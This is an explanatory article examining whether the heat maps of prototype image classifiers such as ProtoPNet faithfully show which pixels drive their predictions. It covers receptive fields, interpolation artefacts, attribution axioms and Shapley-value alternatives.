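# Whether the heat maps of prototype networks show what drives the classifier's decision

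## How a prototype network classifies an image and draws its heat map

A prototype network is an image classifier that scores each class by how closely parts of an image match a set of prototypes, which are feature vectors (lists of numbers) that the network stores during training. It also produces an explanation for its answer. For a photograph labelled as a woodpecker, the explanation consists of pictures of a few prototypes, a number for how well each one matches, and a coloured heat map over the photograph that marks where the match lies.

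Ordinary deep classifiers turn pixels into a label through millions of learned parameters, without giving a reason for the label. Getting a reason requires applying a separate method afterwards, which researchers call a post hoc explanation. Prototype networks are intended to make the explanation part of the calculation, but there is dispute about how much of the display is part of it.

In *This Looks Like That* (2018), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, Chen, Li and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), the standard example of a prototype network. They based it on the way ornithologists and radiologists explain a judgement, by pointing to a part and comparing it with a typical case. They tested the network on two datasets that many later papers also use: CUB-200-2011 (CUB), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and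 Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models. In both, the classes share a general shape and may differ only in some detail, such as the bars on a wing. Training requires only the name of the species or model for each photograph, without any marking of where parts such as the head or wing are.

### From pixels to a class

ProtoPNet's first component is its backbone, an ordinary deep network that turns the image into a coarse grid of feature vectors. Chen and colleagues took the convolutional layers of well-known classifiers (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, in two sizes each), with weights already trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and added two small layers. The input image is 224 by 224 pixels, and the output grid is 7 by 7 cells. Each of the 49 cells holds one vector, called a latent patch, of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. The grid keeps the layout of the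 photograph, so the top-right cell corresponds to the top-right corner. However, the receptive field of a latent patch, which is the set of all input pixels that can affect it, can extend far beyond the corresponding part of the image.

A prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch, and the network compares the two by the distance d between them. It converts the distance into a similarity with the formula

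log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a very small positive number that keeps the fraction finite when the two vectors coincide. Similarity is highest, at log(1/ε), when d is zero. At a distance of 1 it is about 0.69, and it sinks towards zero as the distance grows. The logarithm stretches the differences among close matches: leaving ε aside, a similarity of 6.5 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0015, and a similarity of 2.45 to about 0.094, some sixty times as much.

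Comparing one prototype with all 49 latent patches gives a similarity map, a 7 by 7 grid of numbers. The network keeps only the largest number, a step called max pooling, and uses it as the prototype's similarity score for the image. The other 48 numbers don't affect the prediction, and neither does the position of the largest one. A score of 5 counts the same whether the match is in the middle of the bird or in a corner of the sky.

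Chen and colleagues gave every class ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for the birds and 1,960 for the cars. For each class, the final layer multiplies every similarity score by a weight and adds the products to get a total. The class with the largest total is the prediction. A standard function, the softmax, turns the totals into probabilities.

### How the network learns its prototypes

Training has three stages, which can repeat. The first uses gradient descent, the usual method of improving a network by many small corrections, to adjust the backbone and the prototypes together while the final layer stays fixed. The weights in that layer are 1 between a class and its own prototypes and −0.5 between a class and the prototypes of other classes, so a close match with a cardinal prototype lowers the total of every other species.

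Gradient descent minimises a loss with three terms. The first penalises wrong classifications. The second, the cluster cost, pulls at least one latent patch of every training image towards a prototype of the image's own class. The third, the separation cost, pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. Over many rounds, the patches that help to identify a species gather around that species' prototypes.

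At the end of this stage, a prototype is only a vector found by gradient descent, with no picture attached. The next stage, projection, links it to one. For each prototype, the program searches the training images of the same class for the nearest latent patch and replaces the prototype with a copy of that patch. From then on, the prototype is exactly the vector that the backbone computes for one grid cell of one training photograph. An earlier prototype network by Li and colleagues used a decoder, an additional component that generates pictures from vectors. According to Chen and colleagues, it failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. Projection avoids this problem because it illustrates each prototype with an existing photograph.

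Overwriting the prototypes can change the network's answers, but Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how much the class totals can shift. If the prototypes move only a little compared with their distances from the image's patches, the total for the correct class falls by at most m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and the total for any wrong class rises by at most the same amount. Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much movement the theorem allows. The prediction does not change if the leading class is ahead by at least twice this limit. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is roughly 14 to 16 points, so the guarantee covers only images that the network classifies by a wide margin. The proof also assumes final weights of exactly 1 and 0, which a trained network only approximates.

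Last, the program freezes the backbone and the prototypes and adjusts only the final weights. A penalty pushes the weights between a class and other classes' prototypes from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted few of these negative weights to remain because they let the network classify by elimination, assigning a bird to one species because it does not look like another.

On CUB photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet's accuracy was 76.1 to 80.2 per cent, depending on the backbone, compared with 74.6 to 82.3 per cent for the same backbones without a prototype layer. The prototype layer lowered accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points at most, and raised it with the two VGG backbones. Adding up the totals of several ProtoPNets increased accuracy on cropped images to 84.8 per cent. Accuracy was lower on uncropped photographs, where the three single networks that Chen and colleagues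 trained reached 72.7 to 75.7 per cent.

### The woodpecker example

Chen and colleagues illustrate the calculation by scoring a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker for the correct species and for a similar one, the red-cockaded woodpecker. The best-matching prototype of the correct species has its highest similarity score at the bird's head, and the next one at the wing.

| Class | Prototype | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
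|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker | Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| | Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| | Third in the display | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| | **Class total** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | First in the display | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| | Second in the display | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| | Third in the display | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| | **Class total** | | | **16.886** |

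The weights in these rows hardly differ, so nearly all of the contrast between the two species there comes from the similarity scores. The softmax turns the 15.85-point lead into odds of more than seven million to one in favor of the higher-scoring woodpecker.

The rows for the red-bellied woodpecker add up to 16.929 points, a little over half of its total, and the rest comes from prototypes that the figure leaves out. The red-cockaded woodpecker gets nearly 17 points from a photograph of a different bird because similarity is always above zero and the network takes the maximum over the grid. Every prototype therefore contributes the score of its best match, however poor. As a result, a class total is meaningful only in comparison with the totals of the other classes.

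### Drawing the heat map

After the network has classified the image, a separate procedure draws the heat map. It takes the similarity map, whose 49 numbers the network computed on the way to the score, and enlarges it to the size of the photograph. This step, called upsampling, uses an interpolation formula to fill in the values between the grid points without using the network. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) describes the formula as bicubic interpolation, a common way of enlarging digital images. The 49 numbers become 50,176, one for each pixel, and a colour scale turns them into the heat map. The map's smooth contours come from the interpolation. The network's own output has no detail finer than one cell, which corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels on the photograph.

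A box then marks the part that is supposed to match. Chen and colleagues draw the smallest rectangle that encloses every pixel whose enlarged value is in the top 5 per cent. These pixels number about 2,500, equal in area to two and a half cells, but the rectangle can be much larger. If two distant cells have nearly the same similarity, pixels around both can fall in the top 5 per cent, and the box then covers everything between them, even though the score came from only one cell.

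The 5 per cent is a convention, and papers differ on it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, use the top 10 per cent and attribute that figure to the original ProtoPNet paper, although its text gives the 95th percentile. Their boxes enclose at least 5,000 pixels. The later ProtoTree sets every cell except the highest-scoring one to zero before enlarging the map, as Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. The same similarity map can therefore appear as a broad patch or as a small spot on a single feature, so comparing boxes across papers requires knowing which rule each paper used.

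The same procedure produces the picture of the prototype. The program feeds the source photograph through the network and computes the similarity map between the prototype and the photograph's latent patches, one of which is identical to the prototype after projection. Then it enlarges the map and cuts the box out of the photograph. The network stores and compares the prototype as a vector. The small picture of a woodpecker's head that a viewer sees is a rectangle from a training photograph, selected by interpolation and a percentile rule.

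Drawing the heat map does not affect the prediction. A programmer could change the interpolation formula or the percentage, move the boxes, or delete the drawing code, and the network would still return the same class with the same 32.736 points. Chen and colleagues justify the drawing by arguing that the similarity map preserves the spatial arrangement of the backbone's output, so its peak should fall on the matching part of the image. Carmichael and colleagues point out that most papers extending ProtoPNet do not discuss this step.

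### Later designs

Researchers have since changed almost every other component. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, which places the prototypes at the branching points of a decision tree. A tree for CUB has roughly 200 prototypes, and a typical image passes about eight of them before the tree assigns it a species.

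*Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces TesNet, which keeps the ten prototypes per class but trains them to be at right angles to one another, so that each captures something different. TesNet measures similarity by an inner product instead of a distance. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProtoPool, in which the species share a pool of 202 prototypes, so that two species of yellow warbler can both use the same patch of yellow feathers. A ProtoPool score is a prototype's highest similarity minus its average similarity, which favours prototypes that match in one small area.

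PIP-Net differs most from the original ProtoPNet. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, first train the network to assign the same prototype to two altered copies of the same image patch, before it learns any classes. It allows no negative weights, and it can output no class when no relevant prototype is present, whereas ProtoPNet always assigns points to classes. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) builds its network, YoursProtoP, on PIP-Net.

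The drawing procedure has changed less than the networks have. According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, TesNet, ProtoPool and several other variants inherit their code from ProtoPNet. Any fault in the original drawing procedure could therefore affect them too.

### What the display asserts

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The paper is about software that processes language, but the distinction applies unchanged to images.

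To show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ, Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, trust the model more when they see them, and so make better decisions. Yet the highlights carry no information about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for instance when a judge weighs a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

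Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against taking a design's reputation as evidence. They argue that researchers have to verify the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable", using the same tests they would apply to a post hoc method. A heat map is also a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, and researchers can design tests that it might fail. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation would pass every such test, so they ask researchers to judge faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

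Even a single grade would be too coarse for a prototype network, because its display combines several claims that can be true or false independently. The *score claim* is that the displayed prototype scores account for the predicted class. In the woodpecker example, the network classified the photograph as a red-bellied woodpecker because that species' prototypes collected 32.736 points, more than any other species'. The arithmetic of the final layer supports this claim, though the printed rows show barely half of the points.

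The *location claim* is that the highlighted pixels produced the similarity score, for example that the 6.499 came from the pixels inside the box on the bird's head. No step of the classification establishes this claim, which depends on whether upsampling a 7 by 7 grid matches each score to the pixels that produced it.

The *resemblance claim* is that the highlighted region and the prototype match in a way a person can see. The network measures only the distance between two vectors. According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, prototype networks assume that vectors close together in the feature space belong to image parts that look alike. The display gives only a number, so viewers decide for themselves what the likeness is, perhaps the red of the crown or the shape of the bill.

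The totals could be right even if the box covers the wrong pixels, and a correctly placed box could surround a head that matched its prototype for a reason no viewer would guess. A person who sees two woodpecker heads side by side will probably accept the totals, the box's position, and the apparent reason for the match all at once.

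## The case that the explanation is the computation itself

The designers of prototype networks consider the display faithful because the network computes its answer from the comparisons shown. Chen and colleagues write that ProtoPNet's explanations, unlike post hoc ones, are "actually used during classification". Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist and co-author of ProtoPNet, describes the prototypes and their weighted similarities as "the actual computations of the model" in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Other researchers repeat the argument. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which introduces a classifier for chest X-rays, contrasts ProtoPNet with saliency methods because ProtoPNet's explanation is part of the forward pass, the calculation from image to label.

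### From the scores to the class

ProtoPNet's final layer receives only the prototypes' similarity scores. It has no bias term, which would add a fixed amount to a class's total whatever the image. Two photographs with the same 2,000 scores therefore get the same probabilities, however different they look.

The second step is that each class total is an exact weighted sum:

total for class k = Σ w(k, j) × s(j), summed over all prototypes j,

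where s(j) is the similarity score of prototype j and w(k, j) is its weight for class k. It follows that if one score changes by Δ while the others stay fixed, the total changes by exactly w(k, j) × Δ. In the woodpecker example, the head prototype has a weight of 1.180, so a score one point lower would cost the red-bellied woodpecker 1.180 points. Without that prototype its total would be 25.067, still well ahead of the red-cockaded woodpecker's 16.886. Without all three of the printed prototypes it would be 15.807, just behind (assuming that the three have next to no weight for the other species). Anyone holding the score sheet can work this out without running the network again.

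This is a real advantage, but it applies to changes in the scores, not in the photograph. The network compares all 2,000 prototypes with the same 49 latent patches, so repainting the bird's head would probably change many scores, and a reader couldn't predict which ones from the score sheet.

### Explanations fitted afterwards

Rudin's objection to post hoc explanation starts with the argument that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent.

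Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model fitted to the predictions could reproduce them fairly well using race. A judge who read the second model's explanation would then be told that the defendant's race was the reason. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

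Saliency maps have a different weakness. They show where the relevant pixels are but not how the model uses them. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so neither gives a reason to prefer the dog. ProtoPNet's score sheets for two classes do differ, and that difference decides the label.

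However, by Rudin's own standard, the heat map is post hoc, because the program draws it only after the network has classified the image. The prototype vectors, scores and weights are "actually used during classification", but the coloured overlay is not.

### What projection adds

Like a prototype network, an ordinary ResNet computes each class total as an exact weighted sum, in its case of features averaged over the grid. However, nothing in the ResNet ties each feature to a picture. A researcher could search the training photographs for whatever activates a feature most strongly and call the result a prototype, but Chen and colleagues point out that such a prototype plays no part in the model's calculation.

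Projection replaces each prototype with a copy of a real training patch, so the network really does compare the new image with a stored case. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, including Chen and Rudin, argue in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) that a network needs projection or an equivalent step to be called interpretable at all. Without it, they argue, a prototype is an arbitrary vector, and even the nearest training patch may be far from it. They criticise ProtoPFormer, a prototype network built on a vision transformer (a type of network that exchanges information among all parts of an image), for leaving out projection, which its developers had found lowered accuracy.

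Theorem 2.1 in the ProtoPNet paper, which limits how far projection can shift the class totals, addresses this danger. Take an image that the network classifies correctly before projection. For each prototype, let d be the distance to the image's nearest latent patch before the prototype moves. The theorem needs four conditions, for some number δ between 0 and 1:

1. The nearest latent patch to each prototype is the same one before and after the move.
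2. Each prototype of the correct class moves by at most (√(1 + δ) − 1) × d, and its d is at most √(1 − δ).
3. Each prototype of a wrong class moves by at most θ × d − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ), and ε is the small constant in the similarity formula.
4. Every class has the same number of prototypes, m, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for all others.

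Under these conditions, the correct class's score can fall by at most the limit given earlier, m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and any wrong class's score can rise by at most the same amount.

The two factors come from the similarity formula, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)). For a prototype of the correct class, the second condition lets the squared distance grow by a factor of at most 1 + δ, so the denominator grows by no more than that. The numerator starts at no more than 2 − δ and can't fall below 1, so it shrinks by a factor of at most 2 − δ. One score can therefore fall by at most log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and the sum of m scores by at most m times that amount.

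With δ at 0.5, prototypes of the correct class may move by 22 per cent of their distance from the nearest patch, and those of wrong classes by about 18 per cent. The required lead is then 16.2 points, twice the limit, so even the woodpecker's lead of 15.85 points would fall just short. The limit is also loose, because it never drops below m log 2, or 6.9 points for ten prototypes, even when the prototypes hardly move and the true effect must be close to zero.

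In practice, the theorem matters less than whether projection preserves accuracy. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, report that projection can lower accuracy early in training and that the effect settles down later. They therefore track accuracy just before and just after projection to decide when to stop training.

The theorem compares a network's labels before and after a swap of vectors. All its distances are between vectors in the feature space. It doesn't involve pixels, so it can't justify placing the box on the woodpecker's head.

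### The defence of the location claim

The arithmetic of the scores can't justify where the box is drawn either. Suppose the 49 latent patches were shuffled into a random order just before being compared with the prototypes. Each prototype's largest similarity would stay the same, as would every score, total and label. Each step of the argument from the wiring would still hold, but the heat maps would highlight the wrong places. The claim about location therefore needs a separate argument, which has to come from the backbone.

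The defence builds on Chen and colleagues' point that the similarity map keeps the spatial layout of the backbone's output. A convolutional layer computes each output number from a small window around the corresponding position in its input, using the same weights everywhere. If the bird moves one cell to the right, the pattern it produces should move with it, apart from effects at the edges. The two layers that ProtoPNet adds and its prototypes all have single-cell windows, so all mixing between positions happens inside the backbone.

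Stacked layers mix information from many pixels, because each layer widens the area that can affect a latent patch, but the pixels in that area have very unequal influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed this by measuring how much an output number changes when a pixel changes slightly. A pixel near the centre can reach the output by many routes through the layers, and a pixel at the edge by very few. For example, in a single row of pixels with layers whose windows are two pixels wide, five pixels can reach the output after four layers, by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 routes. After ten layers, eleven pixels can reach it, the middle one by 252 routes and those at the ends by one each.

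With equal weights, a pixel's influence is proportional to its number of routes, and the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve as layers are added. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the effective receptive field, the part with appreciable influence, is a shrinking share of the whole. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with random weights. They also trained a network with a receptive field 505 pixels wide to label street scenes. Its effective receptive field was about 100 pixels across before training and nearly 150 after, or about 7 per cent of the full area.

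For a prototype network, this is the best reason to think that a peak in the similarity map lies near the pixels responsible for it, though "near" could still mean a wide area. A circle 150 pixels across would cover two thirds of the width of ProtoPNet's 224-pixel photograph, or almost five cells of its grid. That figure comes from the street-scene network, which had a finer grid, so it doesn't carry over directly. But Luo and colleagues found that training and subsampling both widen the effective field, and ProtoPNet's backbones use subsampling to shrink the image 32-fold. Shortcut connections, such as those in ResNets, narrow it.

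The bell curve is also an average over many inputs, so influence in a particular photograph may be spread quite differently. The small influences of thousands of pixels can add up, and the full receptive field may cover the whole image. The defence makes it reasonable to expect a rough match between map and image, perhaps good enough to tell the head from the tail, but it doesn't justify a tight box around the bill.

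It also does not address the resemblance claim. Chen and colleagues infer from a small distance between vectors that the image contains a "similar concept" to the prototype. Their evidence is examples in which the patches nearest to one prototype are all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those nearest to another are all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. These examples make the inference plausible, but a person chose the words "head" and "stripe" after looking at crops that the upsampling procedure had selected.

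### How the claim has changed

Rudin's group has continued to assert the score claim in full in its later work. Willard and colleagues call ProtoPNet's explanations faithful to its predictions because a user can audit each part as a visible comparison followed by a product and a sum. A user can audit the product and the sum but not the comparison, because the user sees two pictures while the network compares vectors. *Fine Annotation Loss and Top-k Analysis in Interpretable Models* (Kim, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) also presents its mammography models as giving step-by-step reasoning for their predictions. Rudin repeated the general case for models that people can understand in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* in August 2026, and mentioned that students were creating a new interpretability framework for computer vision.

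Researchers outside the group have challenged the score claim. The sum is exact only over all the scores, and a display usually shows only a few. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) gives the example of a toy network with five prototypes that distinguishes royal from emperor penguins. Its highest score, 8, is for a royal penguin's beak, and a display limited to the top prototype presents that beak as the reason. A reader can conclude only that the other four scores are no higher than 8. The network could classify another image with the same top match as an emperor penguin, so the beak alone doesn't justify the answer.

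Chen and Rudin, who helped develop ProtoPNet, have acknowledged problems with prototype networks in later papers with other colleagues. Ma and colleagues, writing with them, describe these networks as models in which "all calculations can be visibly checked", but concede that their own network can misplace locations. They add that convolutional networks have the same problem because the receptive fields of deep layers often grow to cover the entire image. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, also written with Chen and Rudin, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) write that interpretability lets users verify a model's reasoning, but their conclusion acknowledges "standing concerns around the interpretability of ProtoPNets" and leaves these to future designs.

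Those concerns affect how people use the heat maps. Donnelly and colleagues inspected a skin-lesion classifier with 21 prototypes and marked ten as faulty because they did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. A prototype that appears to miss the lesion reveals a flaw in the model if the heat maps are accurate, but if they aren't, the prototype may be responding to the lesion while its heat map highlights the wrong area.

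## Two objections: the map is misplaced, and the reason for the match is hidden

The two main objections to prototype networks concern the heat maps, not how the scores are calculated. The first is that the heat map highlights the wrong pixels. The second is that even a correctly placed heat map would not show why the network matched the two patches.

### Upsampling ignores the backbone

Carmichael and colleagues object that upsampling works the same way no matter which backbone produced the similarity map. It always assigns the top-right cell to the top-right corner of the photograph, even if the backbone computed that cell from pixels elsewhere.

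Their example is a backbone that transposes its output grid, swapping its rows and columns. If a head prototype's best match was in row 2, column 6, near the top right, it moves to row 6, column 2. As with shuffled patches, the scores stay the same, but the heat map now peaks near the bottom left, perhaps on a branch.

*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual defence of the heat map, that convolutional layers keep the layout of the photograph, is not enough. Its example, which nobody would use as a bird classifier, is a network of two ordinary convolutional layers. Each layer has a window three pixels wide and three high, with a weight of 1 in the top-left corner and 0 everywhere else, so it copies its input one pixel down and to the right. The second layer also keeps only every other position. If the input is a 3 by 3 image that is blank except for its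 top-left pixel, the output is a 2 by 2 grid that is zero except for its bottom-right cell. Upsampling that grid highlights the bottom-right of the image, which is blank.

In a larger image, moving the bright pixel would move the output with it, as the defence requires, but the heat map would always be off by about the same amount. Trained backbones have weights throughout their windows, so shifts in different directions probably largely cancel. The example proves that convolution alone doesn't guarantee a correct heat map, but it doesn't show how far off the heat maps of trained networks are.

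### How receptive fields grow

Carmichael and colleagues also argue that a latent patch depends on far more of the photograph than the heat map highlights. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the width r of a receptive field in pixels:

r = 1 + Σ (k(l) − 1) × S(l), summed over all layers l,

where k(l) is the width of layer l's window and S(l) is the distance, in pixels of the photograph, between neighbouring positions in that layer's input.

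VGG19, one of ProtoPNet's original backbones, has 16 convolutional layers in five blocks, all with windows three positions wide. Each block ends with a pooling layer, which has a window two positions wide and halves the width and height of the grid. If S is the distance in input pixels between neighbouring grid positions, a convolutional layer adds 2 × S pixels to the width of the receptive field and a pooling layer adds S. Each pooling layer also doubles S, so the later layers add much more than the early ones.

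| Block | Convolutional layers | S in pixels | Added width | Receptive field so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 × 8 + 4 = 36 | 52 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 × 16 + 8 = 72 | 124 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 4 × 32 + 16 = 144 | 268 |

The final receptive field is 268 pixels wide and the photograph only 224, so the latent patch in the middle of the grid can depend on every pixel. A patch in a corner of the grid can depend on a square of 150 by 150 pixels, or 45 per cent of the photograph, because the rest of its receptive field lies beyond the border. The average over all 49 patches is 70.4 per cent, as Carmichael and colleagues report. ProtoPNet's two added layers don't change this average.

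Carmichael and colleagues call this the lowest average among the backbones in earlier work, but their own results give 52.5 per cent for VGG16, which Chen and colleagues also used. Either way, the VGG networks are exceptions. Most published prototype networks use backbones like ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, whose receptive fields are 483 and 1,507 pixels wide, large enough for every latent patch to depend on the whole photograph. Carmichael and colleagues therefore question whether it is fair to mark about 5 per cent of the pixels as the source of a score that depends on all of them.

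Wide receptive fields also seem to be useful. Araujo and colleagues found that, across well-known networks, accuracy on ImageNet rises roughly with the logarithm of the receptive field's width, although they note that other features of those networks contribute too. Designers who shrink the receptive field to make the heat map more accurate, as Carmichael and colleagues do, may lose some classification accuracy.

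Upsampling looks more accurate when judged by the formula for the position of a receptive field. In VGG16 and VGG19, each latent patch's receptive field (ignoring the photograph's borders) is centred exactly on the 32-pixel square that upsampling assigns to it. In ResNet-50, the values that Araujo and colleagues list put the centre 13.5 pixels further up and to the left, so a heat map for that network would be nearly half a cell too low and too far to the right. That error could move a highlight from a bird's bill to its throat, but not from its head to its tail.

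### Detail that the network did not compute

Interpolation also makes the heat map look more precise than it is. Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* that any gradient visible in the overlay is probably an artefact of the enlargement. If the edge of a highlight follows the curve of the bill, this is a coincidence.

The brightest point of the heat map can fall where the network computed no similarity. Suppose four neighbouring cells in a row have similarities of 1, 5, 5 and 1. Halfway between the two middle cells, a common form of cubic interpolation multiplies the four numbers by −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 and adds the results, which gives 5.5. The heat map is then brightest on the border between two cells, with a value higher than any in the similarity map. Carmichael and colleagues think such pictures lead non-experts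 to believe that someone has estimated the importance of each pixel.

Drawing the 49 cells as plain squares easily fixes this problem, because the squares show the map's actual resolution. They would still be in the wrong place if the backbone had moved the information.

### The axioms that the heat maps violate

Wolf and colleagues state the objection about location more formally. They collect six axioms that other researchers proposed for attribution methods, which assign each pixel a share of the credit for a model's output. They call a method faithful only if it satisfies all six, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Wolf and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet's heat maps violate three of the axioms and that the logarithm ProtoPNet uses violates a fourth.

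| Axiom | Requirement | Problem in ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | A pixel that has no effect on the output gets no credit | Upsampling can highlight pixels that have no effect |
| Completeness | The credits add up to the difference between two outputs | The score comes from one cell, so the sum over the whole heat map doesn't match it |
| Sensitivity | A pixel whose change alters the output gets some credit | The 95th-percentile rule discards pixels that have an effect |
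| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of other models, so are its credits | The logarithm comes between the distances and the class totals |
| Implementation invariance | Models that always give the same output get the same credits | Wolf and colleagues name none |
| Symmetry | Pixels that the model treats interchangeably get equal credit | Wolf and colleagues name none |

The transposition example suggests that the heat maps also violate implementation invariance, because the original network and the transposed one produce the same output for every photograph but different heat maps.

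The violation of the dummy axiom is the most serious, because a heat map that highlights pixels with no effect is wrong about location however it is read. Wolf and colleagues prove with their two-layer network that this can happen. Linearity fails only if the distances are the quantity to explain, since the class totals are an exact weighted sum of the similarity scores. Completeness matters to someone who wants to add up the credits of pixels, but Chen and colleagues never proposed using a heat map that way.

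### Shapley values as a replacement

Wolf and colleagues propose keeping the prototype network but replacing the heat map with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players here are pixels, and a pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that pixel to a group of other pixels, with every pixel outside the group set to a fixed baseline value.

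For example, suppose an image has two pixels, A and B, and its score is 0 when both are blank, 2 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 6 with both. A adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. B adds 0 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 2. The two values add up to 6, the whole score, as completeness requires. A pixel that never changed the score would get 0, which satisfies the dummy axiom. The calculation uses only the model's outputs, so two models that give the same output for every input get the same values.

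Their method, ProtoPFaith, computes these values for the squared distance between a prototype and its nearest latent patch. Wolf and colleagues leave out ProtoPNet's logarithm to make the class totals linear in the distances, so they explain a slightly altered ProtoPNet.

Computing exact Shapley values would require running the network on every possible subset of the pixels, which is impossible for a photograph. Wolf and colleagues use an approximation called DASP, which replaces all the possible pixel groups of a given size with a mean and a variance and passes these through the network. One image still takes about 90 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. The exact values satisfy the axioms, but how closely the approximate values satisfy them depends on how good the approximation is.

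To compare the two kinds of map, Wolf and colleagues took the training image that each prototype came from, whose distance to the prototype is zero after projection. They set pixels to zero one after another, starting with those ranked highest in the map, and recorded how far the distance rose. Their measure is negative, and values further below zero mean that the highly ranked pixels mattered more. The images came from CUB, Stanford Dogs and RSNA, a collection of chest X-rays with and without pneumonia.

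| Dataset | Backbone | ProtoPNet's heat map | ProtoPFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ResNeXt50 | −0.000446 | −3.72 |
| CUB | ResNet50 | −0.000223 | −2.85 |
| CUB | Wide-ResNet50 | −0.000834 | −3.08 |
| Stanford Dogs | ResNeXt50 | −0.001767 | −1.85 |
| Stanford Dogs | ResNet50 | −0.000516 | −3.01 |
| Stanford Dogs | Wide-ResNet50 | −0.000717 | −3.01 |
| RSNA | ConvNet | −0.001360 | −8.82 |
| RSNA | ResNet | −0.000012 | −31.91 |

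ProtoPFaith does more than 1,000 times better in every row. The largest gap comes from a faulty model, a ResNet that learned only three distinct prototypes for the two classes.

The factor probably overstates how bad the original heat maps are. ProtoPFaith ranks pixels by the effect of replacing them with a baseline value, and the test replaces pixels with zero, so the method and the test measure nearly the same thing. Its pixels may also be scattered over the photograph, and blanking them would then create an unnatural speckle that could disturb the network more than one blank spot would. The results show that other pixels affect the distance much more than the ones the heat map ranks first. But Wolf and colleagues do not report results for a random order, so the results don't show whether the heat map is better than chance.

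ProtoPNet's heat maps for prototypes mostly show one small spot, while ProtoPFaith's cover a bird's head and body and large parts of the background. Wolf and colleagues conclude from ProtoPFaith's maps that the prototypes encode most of the image. On the chest X-rays, ProtoPNet's heat maps are mostly in the background, while ProtoPFaith's include parts of the lung and sometimes leave out the ribs in front of it.

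Wolf and colleagues admit that their improved maps are harder to interpret. If a prototype encodes most of a photograph, there is no small picture to cut out and show, so a viewer can no longer read the explanation as one part looking like another. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) also uses a method that traces each similarity score back through the network to the pixels.

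### Possible and actual influence

Most pixels in a receptive field may have hardly any effect. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet with a receptive field of 74 pixels on images 32 pixels wide. Its effective receptive field grew during training but still did not fill the image.

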